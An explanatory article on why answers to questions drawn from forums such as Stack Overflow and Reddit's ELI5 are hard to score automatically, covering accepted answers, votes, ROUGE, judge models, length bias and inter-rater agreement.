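# Why answers to real questions from online forums are hard to score automatically

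## How forum threads become test questions, and what makes their answers hard to score

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions together with a method for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks take their questions from public forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other; Stack Exchange, the wider network of question-and-answer sites it belongs to; Reddit, a collection of discussion boards; and GitHub, where software projects keep their code and discuss bugs. Researchers call the questions and replies on these sites, along with their votes and acceptance marks, community question-and-answer data. These questions are attractive because somebody wanted to know the answer. But people who post on forums, unlike examiners, don't write questions with an answer key in mind, and the replies they get often make a poor key.

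### What a thread contains

A Stack Overflow thread opens with a question, for which the asker writes a title and a body, often with code and an error message, and chooses tags from a set list so that people who know the subject can find it. Other users post answers, and may also leave short comments under a question or an answer to ask for a missing detail or warn that a fix no longer works. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and the score of each is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, count more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers on the site. Stack Exchange releases the content of all its sites, including Stack Overflow, in quarterly data dumps, which is one reason so many benchmarks use it.

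The asker can also mark only one answer as accepted. Stack Overflow's *OK, Now Define "Answered"* (2008) describes this as "a simple social convention" between asker and answerer, and whoever wrote the accepted answer earns 15 reputation points. Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself, says the mark shows which answer solved the problem or answered the question most thoroughly. These can be different answers, since one may give a quick fix and another a full explanation. Microsoft, which runs a similar site for its own products, warns users that an accepted answer "is not always the best or final answer".

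Voters sometimes score another answer far above the one the asker accepted. Stack Overflow gives its Populist badge to a user whose answer has the highest score in the thread and more than double the score of an accepted answer that scored above 10. Twenty-one people earned it in February 2026. According to Stack Overflow (2026), some of these answers show another approach to the problem, and others replace an outdated solution. A benchmark builder who copies the accepted answer from such a thread gets the one that voters liked much less. The builder could take the top-voted answer instead, but votes have weaknesses too.

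### From thread to test item

Someone building a test from forum threads usually starts with a data dump and filters it. Typical filters keep a thread only if it has an accepted answer, if its score passes a minimum, and if a stranger can understand the question without a missing screenshot. The builder then tidies the question and stores it as the prompt. One of the human answers often becomes the reference answer, which a grader compares with the model's answer. At test time the model gets only the question.

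Older benchmarks required less of the programs they tested. In *SemEval-2016 Task 3*, Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues (2016) ran a competition on threads from Qatar Living, a forum for people who live in Qatar. For each of a set of questions, they searched the forum for related threads, dropped those with fewer than ten comments or a question longer than 2,000 characters, and kept the ten highest-ranked, with the first ten comments in each. Crowd workers labelled every comment. "Good" meant that some part of the comment directly answered at least one part of the question, "Potentially Useful" meant that it gave helpful information without answering, and "Bad" covered the rest, including jokes, thanks and quarrels. In the simplest task, programs had to rank a thread's ten comments with the Good ones on top, and Potentially Useful counted as Bad. The best program scored 79.19 out of 100. Ranking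 100 comments from ten related threads by their usefulness to a new question was much harder, and the best score was 55.41.

This design saves the organisers from having to judge new answers, because people have already read and labelled everything a program can put forward. When a language model writes its own answer, no annotator has seen the text, so somebody or something has to judge it. The label "Good" means only that a comment addresses the question, so a confident wrong answer can receive it as well as a right one.

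### Why the answers resist scoring

Long answers mix essential points with optional ones. Suppose someone asks how to undo the last commit in Git, a tool programmers use to record versions of their code, without losing any work. A good answer might give one command, explain what it does to the recorded history, warn against using it once colleagues have a copy of the commit, mention a graphical program that does the same job, and end with a link. The command is essential and the graphical program is optional, but the warning is vital only if the asker works in a team. A grader who uses this answer as the reference has to decide how much to penalize a model for leaving out each part. Nothing in the thread shows how to decide, because readers vote on the answer as a whole.

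Questions that ask for opinions have no single correct answer. In the Qatar Living data, one person asks for the best bank to open an account with, hoping for good interest rates on loans and credit cards. In a related thread, someone asks which bank in Doha others have found good. One reply recommends IBQ to anyone with a salary above 25,000, who will get a personal banking officer. Another is just "West bank" and a row of question marks. The first is clearly more helpful, and a grader could fairly score it higher. A grader could also check any interest rate that a reply quoted. But if a benchmark used IBQ as its reference answer, a model that recommended a different bank for good reasons would lose marks just for having a different opinion.

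Practical problems usually have several working solutions. In PHP, a programming language for websites, one way to get a file's extension (the "jpg" in "photo.jpg") is to call pathinfo, a built-in function that returns the parts of a file path. Another is to split the file's name at the last dot and keep what comes after it. If the reference answer uses pathinfo and every file name contains a dot, the split is a valid alternative, meaning a correct answer that differs from the reference answer. A name without a dot, such as README, has no extension, so the split would need an extra check. Threads rarely list every valid alternative, and a model may well find one that nobody posted.

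### Which questions the sites let in

A forum's rules partly determine how many opinion questions reach a dataset. For most of its history, Stack Overflow tried to keep them out. Its post *Good Subjective, Bad Subjective* (2010) quotes the rule from the site's FAQ: "Avoid asking questions that are subjective, argumentative, or require extended discussion." Users could close a question that broke this rule, which stops new answers. According to the post, the rule was needed because, as a forum grows, discussion drowns out knowledgeable people and readers stop learning.

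The same post concedes that programming is not always a hard science, and that some questions are about good practice and experience, not just whether code compiles. It therefore sets out six guidelines for subjective questions that deserve to stay open. Among other things, such questions should draw long answers that explain how and why, invite people to share experiences over opinions, and require opinions to be backed by facts or references. These rules are sensible for readers but awkward for anyone who later wants to score the answers, because the opinion questions that survived were the ones with long answers based on personal experience.

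The rule has since loosened. Stack Overflow (2025) acknowledged in its November update that it had historically closed questions for being subjective or for lacking a single accepted solution, and invited users to sign up for early access to a new open-ended question type. It opened the experiment to everyone on 19 February 2026. Benchmarks that draw on older dumps still reflect the old rule, while newer dumps will probably contain more opinion. Neither version of the rule addresses long answers or valid alternative answers, which are common even in factual threads.

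Reddit lets each forum's volunteer moderators make most of the decisions about which questions to allow, and many of its forums exist to collect opinions. People go to r/AskReddit for other people's views and stories, and to r/relationship_advice for help with a partner or a parent. Someone who builds a test from forums like these gets questions that Stack Overflow's users would have closed.

### Scoring by shared words

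The simplest way to grade an answer is to count the words or phrases it shares with the reference answer. Word-overlap metrics like this include ROUGE, which is often used for long answers. It is a family of four measures that Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) for grading computer-written summaries against human ones. People who summarise the same article tend to reuse its words, but people who solve the same problem in different ways have no common text to draw on.

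The variant ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call the length of that sequence L, the number of words in the model's answer m, and the number in the reference answer n. Then:

- Precision = L/m, the share of the model's answer that matches the reference.
- Recall = L/n, the share of the reference that the model's answer covers.
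- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2L/(m + n).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. Galileo's *Understanding ROUGE Scores*, a guide from a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, recommends it as the main score when a grader wants to reward neither padding nor brevity.

BLEU, an older metric from machine translation, measures what share of the words and short phrases in the model's answer also appear in the reference, and combines the shares for different phrase lengths into one number. A very short answer could score well on these shares alone, so BLEU multiplies the result by a penalty when the answer is shorter than the reference.

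An invented example shows what can go wrong. For the question about file extensions in PHP, the six-word reference answer is "use pathinfo to get the extension". One model gives a valid alternative, and another names the right function but uses it to get the wrong thing.

| Model's answer | Correct? | Words | Longest common subsequence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| split the name at the last dot | Yes | 7 | "the" (1 word) | 1/7 | 1/6 | 2/13 = 0.15 |
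| use pathinfo to get the directory | No | 6 | "use pathinfo to get the" (5 words) | 5/6 | 5/6 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The wrong answer scores more than five times as high as the right one because it differs from the reference in only one word, and ROUGE-L gives "extension" no more weight than "the". Adding reference answers helps, but it may not be enough. If the builder adds a second reference, "take the part after the last dot", and counts whichever match is better, the correct answer shares four words in order with that seven-word reference and its score rises to 8/14, or 0.57. The wrong answer still scores 0.83. Longer answers create a different problem, because any two long English texts share many common words in the same order.

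### Judges, rubrics and agreement

A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. The prompt contains the question, the answer, grading instructions and often a reference answer, and the judge returns a verdict or a score. A capable judge should pass the answer about the last dot and fail the one about the directory, whatever words they share with the reference. But judges tend to score longer answers higher regardless of content, a fault called length bias. A judge instructed to look for a match with the reference may also fail a valid alternative, for much the same reason that ROUGE-L does.

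A rubric, a written set of criteria or score levels, gives a judge model or human grader a firmer basis for scoring. For the PHP question, it might give one point for any method that returns the extension and another for handling a filename with no dot, but no credit just for mentioning pathinfo. Someone who knows PHP has to write that rubric. Criteria general enough to fit every question, such as "the answer is correct and complete", avoid that work but leave the hard decisions to the grader.

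To test whether an automatic grader can replace human graders, researchers have both grade the same items. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Amendola and colleagues used it to evaluate language models that chose the best answer in Stack Overflow threads. The models' choices matched human raters' up to 76% of the time and the asker's accepted answer between 47% and 68% of the time. The study's two sets of threads held 53,571 answers to 24,496 questions and 111,214 answers to 48,268, a little over two answers per question. Guessing would therefore match the accepted answer nearly half the time, which is about as good as the bottom of the models' range.

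Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the agreement rate and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. To get pₑ, one takes each possible verdict, multiplies the share of items to which the first grader gives it by the share to which the second does, and adds up the products. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It measures consistency only, so two graders who make the same mistakes can still reach 1.

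The correction can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person and a judge model grade the same 100 answers. Each calls 90 of them correct, and they give the same grade to 86. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. If each had called only 50 answers correct, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. The low kappa in the first case reflects a real failure, because the judge passed seven of the ten answers that the person rejected.

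## ELI5: long explanations scored by word overlap

"Explain Like I'm Five" is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of topics from jellyfish to banking. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) used it to build *ELI5*, the first large dataset for long-form question answering, in which a program has to write a paragraph or more in reply to an open question. They chose the forum because its answers are supposed to make sense on their own and use plain language. For several years most research on scoring long answers used ELI5, so the problems with word-overlap metrics showed up there first.

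### From threads to reference answers

Fan and colleagues took threads posted up to July 2018 and kept those in which both the question and at least one answer had a score of two or more, meaning someone besides the author had read the thread and approved of it. About 272,000 threads qualified. The highest-scoring answer in each became the reference answer, although in 63% of threads at least one other answer also met the threshold.

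ELI5's reference answers average 130 words, and about 45% of the questions ask why something happens. In a manual review of 500 question-and-answer pairs, 94.5% of the answers fully addressed the question. So the typical reference is a good answer, but the forum's readers could have liked several others.

The team scored models with ROUGE, a metric borrowed from summarisation research. They acknowledged that most questions have several valid answers, but found the average score over the whole test set useful for ranking models of a similar type. They also warned that ROUGE could not be used to compare a system that writes its own sentences with one that copies sentences from web pages. Their results support this warning. Two language models scored 20.5 and 23.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest common subsequence, while a copying system scored 17.5. Yet crowd workers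 judged the language model's answers worse than those of any other system in at least 91% of comparisons. Its explanation of how jellyfish live without brains included the lines "They can not move. They move."

Because a question can have many valid answers, Fan and colleagues also tried giving a model the first 80% of the reference answer and scoring only its attempt at the rest, so that it had to continue one particular explanation. These scores correlated better with human judgements, but the method works only for models that write text in sequence, and it doesn't test whether a model can answer the question unaided. Full-answer ROUGE-L stayed in use, and in 2020 the KILT benchmark put ELI5 on a public leaderboard that used it to measure answer quality.

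### The 2021 critique

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that reached the top of the KILT leaderboard for ELI5, then examined what its score meant. They measured lower bounds by scoring text that made no attempt to answer the question, such as the answer to a random, unrelated training question or the question itself copied five times. For upper bounds, they scored human answers against other human answers to the same question. KILT has an average of about 12 human answers per question, and a submission gets credit for whichever one it matches best.

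| What Krishna and colleagues scored | ROUGE-L on validation questions |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |
| The two most similar human answers | 26.2 |

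Copying the question beat both earlier systems and scored within 1.2 points of the longest human answer. Even the highest human score is only 6.2 points above the copied question's. Any real difference in quality between two models has to fit within that narrow range, where a change in length or style can easily outweigh it. The human scores may be a little low, because people on Reddit can read existing answers before posting and may try to add something different, but that would not explain why copying the question scores 20.

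Longer answers can score higher partly because of how ROUGE-L's F1 is calculated. The formula is twice the number of matched words divided by the combined length of the two answers. If a model adds words to its answer and a fraction r of them extend the common subsequence, the score rises whenever 2r is greater than the current F1. At an F1 of 0.24, 13 matches per 100 added words are enough, and words like "the" and "is" can supply them without any relevant content. The score stops rising only when the answer has matched most of what it can.

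Krishna and colleagues found that their system's answers scored lower when cut short. The first tenth of each answer scored 17.4, the first half 23.4 and the full text 24.4. When they repeated the first half to restore the original length, the answers scored 23.6, so the content of the second half added less than a point.

"What causes traffic?" has many plausible answers. One person might explain that when a driver brakes sharply, the driver behind brakes harder, until cars half a mile back come to a stop. Another might say that too many people leave work at five o'clock, or compare a junction to the neck of an hourglass. These answers are all correct, but they share few words beyond "cars" and "road". If the top-voted reply is the one about braking, a model that explains rush hour gets about the same score as an answer on another subject. More references help only if one of them takes the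 same approach as the model. The margin in the table is small even though each answer was compared with about a dozen references.

The dataset's training and test questions also overlapped. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by comparing questions with TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight, but it missed questions that people had reworded. Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, found the seven most similar training questions for each, and asked crowd workers whether any of the seven meant approximately the same thing. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one did. The workers' agreement was only fair, though the team checked their labels by hand. A system could therefore score well by looking up an answer in the training data. The longest answer to any of the seven similar questions scored 21.1, more than either earlier system.

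This overlap may also explain why relevant Wikipedia passages made little difference to Krishna and colleagues' system, which was designed to read them before writing. When they gave it random passages instead, its score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and people found it hard to say which version answered better.

Finally, the team ran A/B tests, in which a person sees two answers in random order and picks the better one. The system's answers had outscored the longest human answers by about three points on ROUGE-L, but in 203 ratings, people chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with 18% ties. These tests also had weaknesses. Most of the 20 volunteers were computer science students, who often could not tell whether an answer about history or biology was correct, and they spent about two minutes on each pair. But it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to their lack of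 expertise.

### Experts and automatic metrics in 2023

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) replaced the volunteers with 13 specialists hired on the freelancing site Upwork. The specialists covered biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, and each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, choosing the better of two answers and explaining why. The questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5) and a stricter forum, AskHistorians. Xu and colleagues used only posts from the second half of 2021 because GPT-3, the OpenAI model they tested, could have been trained on older ELI5 answers.

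Across the seven fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer to a highly upvoted human one 61.8% of the time on average, though only 24.4% of the time in history. This further weakened the case for word overlap, because scoring an answer by its closeness to the human one makes sense only when the human answer is better, as it nearly always was in 2019.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Xu and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two graders. It was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Two experts picked the same answer about 80% of the time. The other three fields had only one expert each, so agreement couldn't be measured. Xu and colleagues don't treat the disagreements as mistakes, because the experts valued different things, such as completeness or ease of reading, and there is no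 rule for trading one against another. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of 50 expert explanations, compared with 20 of 50 from crowd workers in an earlier OpenAI study of the WebGPT system.

Xu and colleagues then tested 12 automatic metrics on these judgements and on those from the WebGPT study and Krishna and colleagues' A/B tests. That made 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, 854 of coherence and 469 of factual accuracy. A metric got a comparison right if it gave the higher score to the answer that the person preferred. Random choices would be right half the time. The table below combines the results from all sources, weighted by the number of comparisons in each.

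| Method | Overall | Coherence | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 56% | 45% | 61% |
| ROUGE | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning to the reference) | 53% | 59% | 50% |
| BLEURT (a trained model of similarity to the reference) | 53% | 48% | 46% |
| Self-BLEU (repetition within the answer) | 47% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-2 perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 48% | 38% | 37% |
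| Likelihood of the question, given the answer | 55% | 55% | 56% |
| RankGen (how well the answer follows from the question) | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| BARTScore (a summarisation model's rating) | 53% | 53% | 56% |
| QAFactEval* (agreement with source documents) | 53% | 48% | 69% |
| Longformer, trained on human preferences | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| Longformer, also given source documents* | 61% | 54% | 65% |
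| GPT-3, trained on human preferences | 58% | 49% | 55% |

The starred methods need source documents, so their figures cover only the WebGPT comparisons (2,560, 496 and 149). The overall figures for ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT exclude 20 history pairs that had no reference answer.

ROUGE did little better than chance at picking the answer people preferred. On overall quality, picking the longer answer beat every metric that had not been trained on human preferences. On the experts' comparisons, this method was right 68% of the time, one point behind the best trained model. Length is still not a good measure, since WebGPT's annotators preferred the shorter answer 62% of the time when they compared human and model answers for coherence. QAFactEval did best on factual accuracy, which it was designed to check. Xu and colleagues concluded that researchers should grade separate qualities instead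 of giving a single overall score.

### Judge models since 2025

Researchers still use ELI5 as a source of questions. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), for example, takes 10,444 training questions and 1,056 test questions from it. Research on grading long answers, however, has shifted to judge models and other datasets.

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 answers from seven language models, and people graded 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from three sets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, WikiEval has factual questions about Wikipedia pages, and ANTIQUE has open-ended questions from the forum Yahoo! Answers, which supplied two-thirds of the graded answers. For each of the seven models, the team calculated how closely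 the order of an automatic metric's scores followed the order of the human grades. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Grader | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o as judge, general instructions | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o as judge, fine-grained instructions | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

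ROUGE-L was useless on the forum questions but did better than the judge on WikiEval, where a question has one fairly definite answer, so the type of question matters as much as the metric. Even on factual questions, ROUGE-L can be very inaccurate when a model is wordy or phrases things its own way. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares it with a judge model on 200 short factual answers that three people had checked. The judge's agreement with the people was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. However, the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods conflicted, which may exaggerate the gap.

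Fine-grained grading, in which the judge gets more detailed instructions, clearly helped on ASQA and made no difference on WikiEval. On ANTIQUE it improved the correlation for all seven models. The size of that gain is uncertain, because Xian and colleagues' "average" row shows a rise only from 0.83 to 0.85 and does not match the average of the seven figures above it. They also tried nine versions of the judge's prompt, and no single version worked best for every model's answers.

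Each of the three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, gave its own answers higher scores than the other two did, though the ranking of models stayed much the same. With fine-grained instructions, GPT-4o tended to give higher scores to answers that used rarer words, a stylistic trait with no clear link to the human grades on ANTIQUE and WikiEval. All three judges agreed least with human grades on questions that call for evidence and on those that ask about personal experience, which are common on forums.

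*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, many of them inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It excludes questions that ask for personal advice, opinions or recommendations. On a sample of the rest, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout picked the preferred answer 68% to 69% of the time. A simple statistical model combining nine ratings, such as completeness and coherence, did so 68% of the time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked AI-written research reports, which are much longer than forum answers. Pairs of experts agreed only 55% of the time, and a judge can't be expected to predict preferences that experts don't share. Like Xu and colleagues before them, Hwang and colleagues recommend collecting separate human grades for each quality a benchmark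 is meant to measure.

### Length bias

Longer answers can score higher or lower on word-overlap metrics. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, longer answers scored higher, but Xian and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers grew longer. Both can happen because extra words raise the score while much of the reference is still unmatched, but after that they only increase the formula's denominator.

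Comparing meanings instead of words does not remove the problem. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored five small language models on 11,528 opinion questions from r/AskReddit, comparing each answer with every direct reply in the thread. BERTScore's precision ranked the models almost exactly from shortest average answer to longest, and adjusting for length shrank the largest gap between two models from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. Another metric, cosine similarity, easily distinguished real answers from answers to a different question but gave all five models nearly the same score. Nobody rated the answers by hand, so the models may have been about equally good.

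Evidence on whether judge models favor longer answers is mixed. Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that judges show no significant length bias, but their results and conclusion describe one. On ANTIQUE, the judges' scores rose with length more than the human grades did. Jahan and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter in 171. Llama 4 Scout was closer to balanced, at 232 and 199. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, links a doubling of length to a 0.59 rise in judges' scores, even among answers to the same question.

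Such figures don't prove bias on their own, because a longer answer may contain more of what the asker needs. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the two explanations. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher with all six judges. But a set of answers averaging about 230 characters and another averaging about 520 had almost the same mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The judges had a rubric, and the longer answers to a given question scored better because they met more of its criteria. All of these answers were shorter than a typical ELI5 explanation, so the result may not carry over to answers of several paragraphs.

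## Accepted answers and votes as the measure of a good answer

In a forum thread, the asker has accepted an answer and readers have voted, so a benchmark builder could use those signals as the answer key instead of a rubric or word counts. This works only if the community usually picks the better answer and if acceptance and votes depend mainly on quality. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Stack Overflow.

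### How often other readers agree with the asker

Amendola and colleagues studied whether askers on Stack Overflow favour answers from men. This required an independent judgement of quality, so their study also tests the acceptance mark. They took 220 questions with exactly two answers each, one from a man and one from a woman. Software guessed the gender from names and countries. The accepted answer came from a woman in half of the questions. For each question, ten workers with IT jobs, hired through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose the better answer and said how confident they were. They saw only the text, without usernames, votes or reputation scores. The answer with the higher total confidence won. After the team discarded workers who failed an attention check or always gave the same choice, 184 questions remained. The accepted answer won in 66% of them.

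With two answers to choose from, a coin toss would agree with the raters 50% of the time. Corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa, the 66% agreement becomes 0.32. With 184 questions, sampling error alone means the true agreement rate could be from about 59% to 73%. So the mark carries some information, but a benchmark that used it as the answer key would contradict these raters on about one question in three.

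The raters may not be the best judges of which answer was better. They agreed with each other only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, which can be read like kappa. If they picked the two answers about equally often, two raters would have made the same choice only about 65% of the time. The asker also had the actual problem and could try the code on it, so the asker may have made the better choice in some of the 34%.

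The sample is also unusual. Amendola and colleagues left out any question or answer longer than 1,000 characters, although accepted answers in the larger dataset they drew from average 1,160. The test therefore provides little evidence about the long answers that are hardest to grade. Only 0.58% of the questions they collected from 2017 onwards had answers from both a man and a woman by the time of acceptance.

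### Haste, length and display order

Stack Overflow's data doesn't record when an answer was accepted, so Amendola and colleagues assumed that askers accept an answer as soon as it appears, and ignored any posted afterwards. For each of their 220 questions, the accepted answer was therefore the later of the two, and the asker already had another answer to compare it with. This excluded threads where the asker accepted the first answer and someone later posted a better one, which probably makes accepted answers look better than they generally are.

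A second dataset in the same study adds answers posted within a day after the accepted one. All five language models that ranked the answers matched the asker's choice less often on this set, though for one the drop was negligible. The largest drop was from 68% to 64%. Some of the drop is due to these threads having slightly more answers, which makes a chance match less likely, but it also fits the study's suggestion that good late answers go unnoticed.

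Accepted answers also tend to be long. In the first dataset, the accepted answer was the longest in its thread 63% of the time, whereas a randomly chosen answer would be the longest a little under half the time. The accepted answer's author had the higher reputation score in 56% of cases. Neither figure proves bias, since long answers may explain more and experienced users may know more. But askers can see reputation scores, and earlier research cited by Amendola and colleagues found that voters favour high-reputation users whatever the quality of the post.

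Display order also affects votes. Stack Overflow used to pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, whatever its score. It stopped in 2021, and according to Meta Stack Exchange, the site now sorts answers by votes and gives the accepted one no special place. Users had been requesting the change since 2013. Stack Exchange's gaming site debated the same change in September 2021. In *Do we want to unpin the accepted answer from the top?*, one user who had looked through the affected threads argued that top-voted answers tend to be more accurate, broader or more up to date than accepted answers with fewer votes.

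Older data dumps contain votes that people cast while the accepted answer was listed first, so a high score on an accepted answer is not independent evidence of its quality. Sorting by votes also skews scores, because the leading answer gets the most readers. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on this "rich get richer" effect, in which an answer's popularity can diverge from its quality.

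### Answers that go out of date

An accepted answer can be correct when the asker accepts it and wrong a few years later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched a 2017 data dump for answers with a comment containing a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated". They found 52,177, of which 44.1% were accepted answers. For 58.4%, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so many of these answers were probably already out of date when they were posted. A hand check of 669 answers showed that a quarter were false alarms.

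The team then studied 669 answers that really were obsolete. Users had updated only 20.5% of them, and had added a newer answer to the thread in 6.3% of cases. These repairs took 118 days on average. Zhang and colleagues found no asker in the whole collection who had moved the acceptance mark to a different answer.

Answers became obsolete mainly because of changes to software libraries (31.7%) and programming languages (30.9%). Yet 63.8% of the obsolete answers still worked for people with older versions. If a question doesn't name a version, a model may lose benchmark marks for giving the current method when the reference answer uses the old one. It is hard to say how often this happens. Even for node.js, the worst-affected topic, commenters had flagged only 0.36% of answers as outdated, but searching comments misses outdated answers that nobody complained about.

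### Correct answers that don't match

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The questions were split about evenly among conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, and between popular and obscure ones. Two of the researchers checked each ChatGPT answer sentence by sentence against the accepted answer, as well as documentation and tutorials. They found errors in 52% of the answers, and repeated, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these figures are out of date.

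The study's findings about accepted answers don't depend on the model's age. Of ChatGPT's answers, 48% had no errors, but only 22% were consistent with the accepted answer. Even if every consistent answer was correct, 26% of all the answers were correct but differed from the accepted one, which is more than half of the correct answers. For debugging questions the figures are 45% and 17%, so at least 62% of the correct answers differed. Kabir and colleagues noticed that almost half of the correct debugging answers used different logic or a different function or library to produce the same output.

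Their definition of a difference is broad enough to include offering four solutions where the accepted answer has one, which a sensible judge model would not penalize. But a grader that only looks for a match with the accepted answer would fail many good answers. The accepted answer may also be incomplete. Under the criteria that experts wrote for a benchmark called InfiBench, accepted answers score only 52.90%.

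### Testing models against the vote ranking

Votes give more information than an acceptance mark because they rank all the answers. *HumanRankEval* (Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2024) uses that ranking to test language models without asking them to write anything. It gives a model a question with four human answers and measures whether the model assigns higher probability to the more popular ones. As in the Qatar Living competition, people have already judged every answer involved, so the test doesn't have to score valid answers that nobody has rated.

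To score an answer, the test takes the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in it, given the question and the text so far, and adds up the logarithms. It then divides by the number of characters in the answer, C, so that long answers aren't penalized just for being long:

score = (1/C) × Σ log p(token)

Finally, it calculates the Pearson correlation between the model's four scores and the human ranking, and averages the result over all questions.

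Gritta and colleagues kept only questions with at least four answers, at least 40 votes in total and at least five votes per answer. They also dropped answers with tied votes and any question and answer that together ran past 4,000 characters. They chose the more objective topics, where they expected most people to agree on what a good answer is, since votes on matters of opinion may show only which view is popular. The final set has 7,000 questions in 14 topics, including physics, statistics and Python, but also English usage and software engineering, where experts often disagree. Few threads pass these filters, and three of the 14 topics combine smaller sites because none of those sites had 500 suitable questions.

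In November 2023, the team compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The two sets of model scores had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.92 for MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 as a judge, and 0.85 for a leaderboard of knowledge tests.

That lead depends on the choice of correlation formula. When Gritta and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the answers, instead of Pearson, the match with Chatbot Arena fell from 0.96 to 0.85, no better than the knowledge tests. They give the higher match as one reason for preferring Pearson, so the 0.96 is partly a result of picking the formula that fitted best.

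Training data is another difficulty, because a model that has memorized a popular answer will assign it a high probability. Stack Exchange made up 2% of the text used to train Meta's first Llama model. Gritta and colleagues argue that contamination must be low, because otherwise some models would have had inflated scores and the match with Chatbot Arena would have been worse. They concede that this reasoning fails if contamination is spread almost evenly across models, which is possible because so many train on the same public data dumps.

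Even taken at face value, the result shows only that votes are useful when averaged over thousands of carefully filtered questions, not that the top-voted answer to any one question is correct. Gritta and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't mean a model is more factual.

### Training a grader on votes

A builder could also use votes to train an automatic grader. Rosset and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, did this with 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. Their preference model is a small language model that reads a question and an answer and returns a number. During training it saw pairs of answers to the same question and learned to score the one with more votes higher. The more lopsided the votes, the bigger the gap it had to leave. The target gap, m, was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes, so 100 votes against 10 called for a gap of 1, and 20 against 10 for a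 gap of 0.3. The training penalty for each pair was

max(0, m − (score of the preferred answer − score of the other))

which is zero once the gap is big enough.

The model trained on votes alone scored answers that ChatGPT had written from relevant search results lower than human answers to a different question on a related subject. People shown such pairs preferred the ChatGPT answer 83.9% of the time.

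Rosset and colleagues also tested it on pairs of AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, with at least three people judging each pair. It agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, worse than a coin toss. People preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's in 94% of cases, and on those pairs the model agreed with them only 28% of the time. The team then added other kinds of training pairs, one after another:

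| Training pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Votes alone | 38.3% |
| Plus on-topic answers against answers to related questions | 34.2% |
| Plus answers written with search results against answers written without | 56.5% |
| Plus pairs with corrupted facts or irrelevant evidence | 65.9% |
| Plus a merger of the two top-voted answers against lower-voted ones | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge, for comparison | 65.4% |

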